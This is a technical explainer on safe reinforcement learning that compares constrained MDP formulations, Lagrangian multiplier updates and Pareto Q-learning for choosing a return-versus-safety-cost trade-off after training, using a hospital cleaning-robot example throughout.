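# Pareto Q-learning and preference-conditioned networks for choosing a safety trade-off without retraining

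## Safety costs, limits and Pareto fronts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its total reward is the return. The return varies between episodes because of chance in the environment or the policy, so the usual aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over very many episodes.

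A single reward often can't capture everything people want. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The energy the car uses is a safety cost, a second signal that adds up over the episode just as reward does, and the charge in the battery is the limit on that cost. A faster route may use more energy, so someone has to choose a balance between return and cost. People usually choose it before training and train one policy for it. Other methods learn policies for many balances, so that someone can choose among them later without retraining. Pareto Q-learning (2014) does this with a table that holds sets of values, while a single preference-conditioned neural network does it by taking the desired balance as an extra input.

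### A limit, or a second objective

The standard model in this field is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action and a limit $d$ on the total. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and one of the most popular is

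$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Many papers discount both sums, multiplying a reward or cost $h$ steps ahead by $\gamma^h$, with $\gamma$ below 1. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to the similarity between cost and reward. When both have the same discount, a weighted sum of the two signals is an ordinary reward, and its expected total is the same weighted sum of $V_r$ and $V_c$. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore maximize it.

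The other way to state the problem drops the limit and treats low cost as an objective in its own right. The reward becomes a vector with one number for each objective, which makes the model a multi-objective Markov decision process, and the task becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \big(V_r(\pi),\, -V_c(\pi)\big).$$

Taking a maximum over vectors requires a rule for comparing them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, use the customary rule that one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Qiu and colleagues also prove that every policy off the front is dominated by one on it. A user can therefore consider only policies on the front without missing a better one, but the dominance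 rule does not determine which of them to choose.

The two formulations are connected, because solving the constrained problem repeatedly with different values of $d$ traces out the Pareto front. They can also be combined. A safe Pareto front contains the value vectors that are undominated among the policies that respect the limits, which is useful when a person has a firm limit on one cost but is open to different trade-offs among the other objectives.

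### Three policies

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a hospital. Its return is the number of rooms it cleans in a shift, and its cost is the number of times it passes too close to a patient. It has three deterministic policies, and for simplicity each gives the same result every shift. Policy A cleans 10 rooms with 10 close passes, B cleans 4 rooms with 5, and C cleans 2 rooms with none. A policy with a higher return also has a higher cost, so none of the three dominates another, and all three lie on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies.

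Linear scalarisation, the most common way to pick a point from a front, combines the objectives into a weighted sum. Here the sum is return minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
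| Half A, half C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Policy A beats B at every weight below 1.2, and C beats B at every weight above 0.4. These ranges overlap, so B is never the best policy at any weight. The best policy is A up to a weight of 0.8 and C above that. However, if only deterministic policies are allowed, a limit of 5 excludes A, and B is the better of the remaining two, with a return of 4.

The last row of the table is a mixture policy. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, describe how to execute one. Before the first action, the agent draws one policy at random from a fixed distribution, then follows it for the entire episode. The mixture's expected values are the weighted averages of its members' expected values. If the robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between A and C, it cleans 6 rooms on average at an average cost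 of 5. That is two rooms more than B for the same expected cost, so B is no longer on the front once mixtures are allowed.

Plotting return on the vertical axis against cost on the horizontal axis shows why no weighted sum selects B. Each point on the straight line between A and C is a mixture of the two, and at cost 5 the line is at return 6, above B. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a ruler, held at a fixed slope, until it first touches a point. The ruler can touch A or C, or lie along the line between them at a weight of 0.8, but it cannot reach a point below that line. In multi-objective learning, "convex hull" usually means this upper edge, which consists of the value vectors that some weighted sum can select and the mixtures between them. In this example, the hull is the line from C to A.

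Qiu and colleagues prove the general version. If policies may randomise, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, and weighted sums with positive weights find every Pareto-optimal policy. If policies must be deterministic, weighted sums may miss some of them, as they miss B. Qiu and colleagues also note that, even with randomisation, all the points on a flat face share one weight, so the weight does not determine which of them is found. In the example, 0.8 is the weight for A, C and every mixture of the two, so a person who wants an expected cost of exactly 5 cannot specify it by choosing a weight.

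They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. The best values here are a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Policy A falls short by 0 on return and 10 on cost, B by 6 and 5, and C by 8 and 0. With equal weights of one half, and leaving out a small constant, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 3 and 4, so the method selects B. If mixtures are allowed, weights of 5/9 on return and 4/9 on cost select the half-and-half mixture of A and C. The maximum makes the measure hard to optimise with gradients, so there is a smoothed version.

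The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a good reason to choose B even though a coin toss does better, which is that randomisation is hard to justify to people. If chance decides what a customer sees or how a car drives, someone will ask who is accountable for the outcome and why it differed from yesterday's. People may well accept a lower return for a policy that they can explain. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. Merely deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all instances. With randomised policies and a common discount factor, the same question is a set of linear inequalities.

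### A multiplier is a weight that training adjusts

Most constrained methods do not ask a person for $\lambda$. They start from the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price on each unit of cost. For a fixed price the limit $d$ only adds a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, exactly the weighted sum of the table. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the right price depends on the transition probabilities of the environment, which the designer normally does not know. Training therefore searches for it. The usual rule, written here for a cost, is

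$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down while the policy has room to spare.

The three policies show how this method works and how it can fail to settle on a good policy. With a cost limit of $d = 5$, a step size of 0.03 and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0, the learner finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round. It starts with A, whose cost of 10 raises the multiplier by 0.15 per round. After six rounds the multiplier is 0.9 and C becomes the best policy. C's cost of 0 lowers the multiplier to 0.75, which makes A the best policy again, and the two then alternate indefinitely. Over many rounds the average cost is 5 and the average return is 6, which is the best any mixture of the policies can do under this limit. But no single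 round produces a good policy, because stopping the training gives either A, which has twice the allowed cost, or C, which uses none of it.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that an ordinary learning algorithm may miss the wanted mixture even when the search finds the exact multiplier, 0.8 in the example, because A, C and all the other mixtures are maximisers too. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy earns the same against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe once the opponent is free to respond. The post recommends moving the policy slowly and the multiplier fast. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this converged, while the reverse arrangement kept oscillating. According to the post, nearly all the papers that use two speeds use the reverse arrangement. The simulation is thin evidence, and the post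 says its author knew of no complete analysis.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weights are enough. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. From the middle it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or go back. Choosing between the available moves with a fair coin solves the task. Equal weights on the two regions lead to one of three outcomes. If a visit to a region earns less reward than a visit to the middle, the agent returns to the middle every other step, so the regions together get half of its time instead of the two thirds they need. If a visit to a region earns more, the agent settles in one region and never leaves. If both earn the same, every policy earns the same total reward, so the weights don't favor any policy.

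Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. They train one policy that takes the current multiplier as part of its state, so its behaviour can change as the multiplier does. They prove that the long-run averages satisfy the requirements with probability one and that the objective ends within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds the size of a single step's deviation from its requirement. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. The guarantee covers the whole running system but not any one policy that an engineer might take out of it.

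A exceeds the limit by 5 and C stays below it by 5, so alternating between them keeps the signed total of violations near zero even though every second round breaks the limit. Claims about violations during training therefore depend on how violations are counted. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) could bound only the signed total for their Lagrangian algorithms. For their algorithms based on linear programming, they bounded the sum of the excesses alone, which is a stronger result because rounds below the limit can't cancel rounds above it.

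### Occupancy measures

Researchers were writing Markov decision processes as linear programmes long before the 1990s, and Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gives the book-length treatment of the constrained case that later work usually cites. Instead of a policy, one looks for its occupancy measure $q(s,a)$, which records how often the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. In the discounted case, with start distribution $\mu$ and transition probabilities $P$, the programme is

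$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,$$

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} q(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The last line means that the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The objective and constraints are linear in $q$, so standard solvers find the optimum. Dividing $q(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ then gives the policy.

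This picture also explains why the best answer in the example mixes exactly two policies. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) states that the occupancy measures form a polytope and that each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. It also gives the classical bound that an optimal mixture needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints, so one limit requires at most two policies. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy that randomises step by step uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy.

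The programme needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for a robot with a camera. A more important limitation for safety is that an occupancy measure determines only the average return and cost. For example, a policy that tosses a coin once at the start of the episode and a policy that tosses a coin at every step can have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected cost, but quite different distributions of cost across episodes.

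### Average limits and per-episode limits

The constrained problem, as stated so far, has no objection to the half-and-half mixture, although the mixture costs 10 in half of its episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells this out for its own definition of safety: the limit applies to the expected total, and a single trajectory may exceed it. A limit on every episode is a separate condition, which Wachi and colleagues write as

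$$\Pr\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h, a_h) \le d\Big] = 1.$$

With $d = 5$, this condition rules out A, so B is again the best choice, with 4 rooms. That is two rooms fewer per shift than the mixture achieves on average. Whether the stricter limit is worthwhile depends on what the cost represents. If it is electricity, the average matters because the bill is monthly. If ten close passes in one shift mean an injured patient, each shift matters, because a quiet shift the next day does not undo the injury.

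*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the same gap with randomisation at every step. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If damage is limited to 5 in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing 5 units of damage each time. If only expected damage is limited, to $c$, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. For $c = 5$ this probability is 5/6, so one episode in six does no damage and about a third do more than 5 units. Both policies earn the same average reward.

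Expected return, like expected cost, does not show how likely a large loss is. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) compares two investments. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise, while the second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise. Both have an expected return of 8, as does any mixture of them, but an investor who cannot survive a loss of 15 should avoid the second.

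A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad episode. It allows some bad episodes, unlike a limit that must hold with certainty, but it is neither stricter nor looser than a limit on the average. If the robot uses A on one shift in ten and B on the others, only 10% of its shifts exceed 5 close passes, but its expected cost is 5.5, above the limit. The half-and-half mixture meets the average limit but exceeds 5 on half of its shifts. A limit on the average can still guarantee a chance constraint if the cost counts the steps spent in unsafe states. The probability of entering such a state is never larger than the expected count, so an expected cost of at most 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this principle and notes that the converse does not hold. A policy that is unsafe in 5% of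 episodes, for twenty steps each time, has an expected count of 1. Wachi and colleagues also list limits on single steps, such as a speed limit that holds at every moment and may change along the road.

A safety theorem that holds "with high probability" may bound only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method selects for execution has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode under one of those policies can still exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem. Expected cost can't be observed directly, so the experiments estimate it from a finite number of evaluation episodes.

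### When the limit is not known in advance

All the methods so far require $d$ to be fixed before training starts, but the person who sets it may not have decided by then, or may change it later. Suppose the hospital lowers the limit on expected close passes from 5 to 3. The best policy is now to use A on 30% of shifts and C on the rest, which cleans 4.4 rooms on average. The old multiplier doesn't help find this mixture, because it is 0.8 at both limits. If the hospital has kept both A and C, it only has to change the probability of choosing each one, but if it has kept only a network trained for a limit of 5, it has to train again.

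Retraining requires more trial and error in the environment, and Qiu and colleagues give this as their reason for separating exploration from the choice of preferences. Their online algorithm has to explore again for each new set of preference weights, so they propose a variant that explores once, without any preference, and then uses the same data to compute policies for any number of preferences. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the variant needs a number of exploration rounds that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their result concerns weights rather than limits, but retraining for a new limit requires the same kind of extra exploration.

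Choosing a sensible limit is also hard without knowing what other limits would allow. If the hospital insists on deterministic policies and sets the limit at 9, training returns B, with its 4 rooms. The hospital can't tell from that result that allowing a tenth close pass would have added six rooms. It might have refused the trade anyway, but to make that choice, somebody has to see A and B side by side.

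## 1982 to 2014: from set-valued planning to Pareto Q-learning

To show the hospital both A and B, an algorithm has to find the value of every undominated policy. Checking policies one by one is impractical, because 10 states and 4 actions already give over a million deterministic policies, even if the action can depend only on the current state. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards, computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

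### Planning with sets of vectors

White, in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), extended dynamic programming from single numbers to sets of vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, write his rule as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) \oplus \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \mathrm{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

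Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward vector, ND deletes every dominated vector from a set, and $\oplus$ adds one vector to each member of a set. The sum contains the probability-weighted total for every combination of one vector from each possible next state's set. Repeating the rule over all states builds up a set of vectors at the start state, from which a person can choose.

The sets can become very large. White showed that a deterministic policy whose action depends on the time step can dominate the best deterministic policies that ignore time. Suppose an agent spends two steps in one state, with three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Repeating the third action earns (0.8, 0.8), but using each of the other two once earns (1, 1). There are also far more time-dependent policies. With only the first two actions and a discount factor of one half, every sequence of actions has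 a different value and none dominates another, so after 20 steps the set holds over a million vectors. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes the same exponential growth in early dynamic programming. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) shows that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in the vast majority of interesting cases.

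Fixing the limit in advance makes the sets unnecessary. In 1998, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of a donkey between two plates of food, where a thief may take one plate while the donkey eats from the other. The donkey should lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to survive. Gabor and colleagues compare policies by the amount eaten, capped at the survival level, and break ties by the number of thefts. This ordering ranks all policies, so a learner can look for a single best one. However, their recursion applies the cap at every state instead of once at the start, and they acknowledge that it may lose optimal solutions. Suppose the survival level is 5 and, under some policy, the donkey eats 10 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The average is 5, but capping the 10 at 5 before averaging gives 2.5, so the policy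 appears to fail. The error is on the cautious side, because a policy that reaches the survival level with the cap also reaches it without.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, kept the sets but made them smaller. Their convex-hull value iteration uses White's backward rule but keeps only the vectors that are best for some weighted sum. They prove that it finds an optimal policy for every choice of weights. In their example, a guinea pig can run to one of four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No weights make the last stash the best choice, so the method drops it, although no other stash dominates it. A guinea pig that needs at least 0.65 of hay and wants as much carrot as possible should choose that stash, unless it can mix its choices over several runs. The reduction in set size is also not guaranteed,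 because in the worst case every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights.

### Learning the sets by trial and error

White's method and convex-hull value iteration both need the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate:

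$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The small steps average out the randomness in rewards and transitions. Pareto Q-learning, Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, stores sets of vectors in the table instead of numbers. They describe it as the first algorithm of this kind that learns many policies in one run without weighted sums.

The averaging makes this difficult, because an old estimate should be averaged with a new one only if both describe the same policy. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately, the discount is one half, and the next state holds the vectors (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.2). The action's set should then be (0, 0.5) and (0.35, 0.1). At the next visit, the learner has to average (0, 0.5) with half of (0, 1). But the two sets don't record which vectors go together, so the learner could use half of (0.7, 0.2) instead and produce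 a vector that belongs to no policy.

Van Moffaert and Nowé explain why labelling the vectors and copying each label backwards with its vector does not solve this problem well. The agent may later try a new action in the next state and find an undominated vector, say (1, 0), that has no counterpart in the earlier set. Or a vector that looked undominated may turn out to be dominated once the estimates improve, so that its label disappears from one set but not the other. Early in training, vectors can switch repeatedly between dominated and undominated, and the learner would have to start from scratch each time.

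Their solution is to store the immediate reward and the future separately. For each state and action, the table holds the average immediate reward vector $R(s,a)$, the number of visits $n(s,a)$, and a set $N(s,a)$ of undominated future vectors. After each step, the learner updates

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \frac{r - R(s,a)}{n(s,a)}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow \mathrm{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

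and whenever it needs the full set it computes

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) \oplus \gamma N(s,a).$$

The learner averages only $R$, which is a single vector, so it has no vectors to match. It replaces the whole future set $N$ at each visit. If a poor early estimate removes a good vector from $N$, the vector can come back later because the entries for the next state still contain it.

A small example from the paper has a start state with one action, $a$, which earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a second state. There the agent chooses between $b$, $c$ and $d$, which earn (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6), and the episode ends. There is no discounting, and all sets begin empty. If the agent takes $b$ in the first episode, the second state's set becomes (0.9, 0.5). The start state's set becomes (1.1, 0.5) in the next episode, when the agent takes $a$ again. Once the agent has also tried $c$ and $d$ and then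 taken $a$ again, the start state's set is (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).

### Exploring with sets and following a chosen vector

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally picks one at random. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors for each action, so it needs a way to score the sets, and Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three. The first is the hypervolume, the volume of objective space that a set dominates, measured from a reference point that should be as bad as the worst possible outcome. The second counts how many of an action's vectors remain undominated when the sets of all actions in the state are combined. The third and simplest only checks whether an action has at least one such vector, and the agent picks at random among the actions that do.

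In the second state of the example, with the reference point at (0, 0), $b$ has a hypervolume of 0.45, $c$ has 0.8 and $d$ has 0. The hypervolume score therefore always favours $c$, and the agent takes $d$ only through random exploration, even though $d$ belongs to an undominated policy. The other two scores rate the three actions equally, since each has exactly one undominated vector. If one action had ten such vectors and another had one, the count would favour the first, while the simple check would still rate them equally.

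After training, someone picks a vector from the start state's set, and the agent has to find the actions that produce it. The agent has to follow the same policy throughout, because taking any undominated action in each state can lead to a dominated total. Van Moffaert and Nowé show this on an 8 by 8 grid with three Pareto-optimal paths, where an agent can follow one of the three at every step but still get a dominated total by switching between them.

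The separate storage makes this possible. Suppose the chosen vector is (2.2, 0.4). The agent takes $a$, the only action available, and subtracts its average immediate reward, which leaves (2.2, 0.4) − (0.2, 0) = (2.0, 0.4). In the second state it looks for an action whose set contains (2.0, 0.4) and finds $c$. In general, the agent looks for an action and a future vector $q$ in $N(s,a)$ such that $R(s,a) + \gamma q$ equals the current target, and $q$ then becomes the target for the next state. The agent has to remember this target, and it may act differently in the same state when the target differs. It does not need to measure any rewards as it acts, because it subtracts averages already in the table.

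### The experiments

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested the algorithm on three small grid worlds and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the first world, the chance of a random action fell by 0.3% per episode during training. To evaluate the policies, they tracked every vector in the start state's set and calculated the hypervolume of the returns the agent obtained. This is stricter than calculating the hypervolume of the estimates, which could be high even if the agent couldn't follow them.

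The Pyramid world is the only one with random movement. The agent starts in a corner and moves in four directions, and 5% of its moves go to a random neighbouring cell. Each step gives a reward of about -1 on both objectives, and the final cell gives a reward equal to its two coordinates, so the Pareto front is a straight line. With all three scores, the hypervolume came close to that of the true front within 500 iterations. After about 100 iterations, the simple check did slightly better than the other two scores. The hypervolume and count scores kept ranking policies that were equally good in the Pareto sense, so the agent stopped updating some of them. When the agent tracked one particular vector 100 times, its average return approached the estimate.

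The Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure world has three objectives and no randomness. A submarine searches a 10 by 11 grid for ten treasures, which become more valuable with distance. It should find a valuable one quickly while avoiding high water pressure, which increases with depth. Pressure is the objective closest to safety in these experiments. There are ten Pareto-optimal policies, and the three scores performed almost identically.

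The last experiment, on the standard benchmark Deep Sea Treasure, is the only one that compares Pareto Q-learning with other algorithms. The benchmark has two objectives, time and treasure, and ten Pareto-optimal policies that form a non-convex front. The quickest takes 1 move to a treasure worth 1, and the slowest takes 19 moves to one worth 124. Linear scalarisation, run once for each of ten evenly spaced weights, reached a hypervolume of 768. After 200 iterations it found only the two extreme policies. Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation reached 957 with the same weights, although Van Moffaert and Nowé point out that learning with it has no convergence guarantee. An algorithm that picks actions by hypervolume but learns one policy per run ended slightly below the linear method. Pareto Q-learning was slower than the scalarised methods at first, because no weights directed its exploration,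 but it overtook all three baselines whichever score it used, and with the simple check it found all ten policies.

Deep Sea Treasure shows the advantage of keeping whole sets, but it is deterministic and has only ten policies to find. The Pyramid includes chance, but a slip only moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, from which it can still obtain nearly the same returns. The result therefore provides little evidence about environments where chance leads to very different situations.

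### Choosing by a cost limit

The paper does not define a constrained version of Pareto Q-learning, but the finished table needs only one more step to handle a limit. Let each reward vector consist of the reward and the negative of the cost, and write $v_r$ and $v_c$ for the two components of a vector $v$ in the start state's set $V(s_0)$. Once training is over, someone chooses a limit $d$, and the agent tracks

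$$v^\star = \arg\max\,\{\, v_r : v \in V(s_0),\ -v_c \le d \,\}.$$

The hospital discards the vectors whose expected cost is above the limit and picks the one with the highest return from the rest, and the robot follows the corresponding policy. If there are several costs, each can have its own limit. For the hospital's three policies, a limit of 10 gives A, 5 gives B and 3 gives C, with no new training. If no vector is within the limit, the hospital finds out before the robot starts work.

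Deep Sea Treasure shows why the set should include points that weighted sums miss. A limit of 18 moves rules out the treasure worth 124. This leaves the linear method with only the treasure worth 1, whereas Pareto Q-learning still has the eight policies in between. A person who accepts mixtures can also combine two stored policies, one on each side of the limit. Van Moffaert and Nowé warn against doing this everywhere. Mixing a strong drug that has severe side effects with a mild one that does little may look good on average but be wrong for every patient.

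The limit applies only after training. To learn the vector of a high-cost policy, the agent has to try that policy's actions, and the algorithm does not limit the cost of doing so. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is a serious drawback on a real ward.

Applying the limit sooner, by deleting every vector above it as soon as it appears in any state, keeps the sets smaller and saves a great deal of computation. If transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting and costs are never negative, this removes no policy that meets the limit, because a policy that exceeds the limit from a later state onwards also exceeds it from the start. With discounting, the test has to be looser, since a cost $h$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^h$ times its size. A vector in a state that the agent reaches after $h$ steps is certain to break the limit only if its cost is above $d/\gamma^h$.

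When outcomes depend on chance, deleting over-limit vectors early can remove policies that meet the limit on average. Suppose the robot starts its shift in a busy ward with probability one half and in a quiet ward otherwise. In the quiet ward it cleans 20 rooms with no close passes. In the busy ward it can clean 10 rooms with 8 close passes, or wait outside and clean none. If it always cleans, it averages 15 rooms and 4 close passes, which is within a limit of 5. But a learner that deletes over-limit vectors removes the option of cleaning the busy ward, because it has 8 close passes. The only policy left is to wait whenever the ward is busy, which averages 10 rooms. The cap of Gabor and colleagues loses solutions for the same reason, because it compares one branch with a requirement on the average over all branches.

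Early deletion does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit either. Suppose the robot first makes 3 close passes and then, with equal probability, makes 4 more or none. The expected cost is 5 at the start and never higher from any later state, so with a limit of 5 the learner deletes nothing. Yet half of the shifts end with 7 close passes. To delete a vector safely when the limit is on the average, the learner would have to multiply the vector's cost by the probability of reaching the state where it is stored, which depends on the agent's earlier actions.

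### What goes wrong when transitions are random

Van Moffaert and Nowé describe an extension to random transitions. The learner stores a separate average reward and future set for each next state it has seen, and counts how often each state occurs. It then combines one vector from each set, weighted by the observed frequencies. For the two wards, the quiet ward's only vector combines with each of the busy ward's two vectors, which gives the correct averages of 15 rooms with 4 close passes and 10 rooms with none.

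The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible next states. If an action can lead to 3 states and each holds 10 vectors, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations before the learner deletes the dominated ones. With 5 states there are 100,000, and the learner has to repeat the calculation as its estimates change.

Random transitions also make a chosen vector harder to follow. The published tracking procedure assumes deterministic transitions. For random ones, Van Moffaert and Nowé advise taking the action whose stored values are nearest to the target, measured by the sum of the differences on each objective. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 3 close passes and so picks the start state's vector of 10 rooms and no close passes, which requires waiting when the ward is busy. In a busy ward, cleaning (10 rooms, 8 close passes) differs from the target by 8, and waiting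 (no rooms, no close passes) differs by 10, so the robot cleans. Over many shifts it averages 4 close passes, which is above the limit, even though the chosen vector has none.

The target is an average over both wards, so it may not match the vector from either ward. To follow it, the agent must record which vector from each ward went into the average, so that it can switch to the right one when it sees which ward it is in. This is the same matching problem, now across the possible next states.

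Even with exact probabilities, an agent may need to remember its past to achieve some of the combined vectors. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) gives a counterexample to the equations that White proposed in 1982 for problems with a finite number of steps. The equations hold if transitions are deterministic, if there are at most three time steps, or if the agent may use certain policies that depend on the past. Suppose an agent is sent with equal probability down one of two long corridors that meet at the same junction, where it can earn either (2, 0) or (0, 2). Combining the sets gives (1, 1) as one of the starting values, and the agent can earn it by choosing one option after the left corridor and the other after the right. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the time can't do this, because both corridors lead to the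 same place at the same moment and the agent has to remember which one it took.

This also affects the argument that Pareto Q-learning converges. Van Moffaert and Nowé state that they have no formal proof. They argue that White's repeated deletion of dominated vectors converges and that an average of observed rewards obviously does too. Their argument is plausible for deterministic environments where the agent tries every action often enough. With random transitions, the weights in the combinations also change as the agent learns, and a small change in a weight can decide whether a vector is undominated or within the limit. The claim that the algorithm can learn the entire front therefore rests on an informal argument and three small experiments.

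### Deciding state by state

Many multi-objective algorithms store one vector for each state and action instead of a set, and pick the action with a fixed rule such as "the highest return within the limit". *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that this can fail when transitions are random. Such learners, if they have no model of the environment, may never find the policy whose average result is best under the rule, and may even settle on a dominated policy.

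That can happen with a different pair of wards. Each ward occurs with probability one half, and the limit is an average of 5 close passes.

| Ward | Cautious option | Costlier option | Choice within the limit in this ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 5 rooms, 0 passes | 6 rooms, 5 passes | 6 rooms, 5 passes |
| Quiet | 10 rooms, 5 passes | 20 rooms, 6 passes | 10 rooms, 5 passes |

Applying the rule in each ward separately gives an average of 8 rooms and 5 close passes. Taking the cautious option in the busy ward and the option with more close passes in the quiet ward, where it adds ten rooms, gives 12.5 rooms and 3 close passes, which is better on both counts. A robot that considers only the ward it is in cannot tell that this combination is better.

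A common fix for rules that are not weighted sums is to add the reward and cost so far to the state. It doesn't help here, because both totals are still zero when the robot chooses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) identifies a practical drawback as well, which is that an agent that bases its actions on these totals needs someone or something to keep measuring them after it is deployed.

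Pareto Q-learning avoids the mistake when choosing a policy if it combines the sets correctly. The start state's set then includes the option of 12.5 rooms with 3 close passes, and the algorithm selects it under the limit of 5. To carry out the plan, the robot still needs the record of which option belongs to which ward.

### Later repairs and their cost

In the doctoral thesis *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) says that the original Pareto Q-learning update is formulated for deterministic transitions. The thesis develops a version that accounts for all possible next states. This version estimates the transition probabilities from random exploration before the main training and then keeps them fixed, because each change would produce new combinations and make the sets grow even faster. Fixing the estimates makes the method more stable, but any error in them carries over into every expected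 cost.

Röpke also restricts the size of the sets by rounding the values, much as Mandow and colleagues do in planning, and by capping the number of entries for each state and action. When a set is too large, the method groups similar entries and keeps a random member of each group. If there is a firm safety limit, rounding can make a policy just above the limit appear to be just below it, and the cap may discard the only policy that achieves a good return within the limit.

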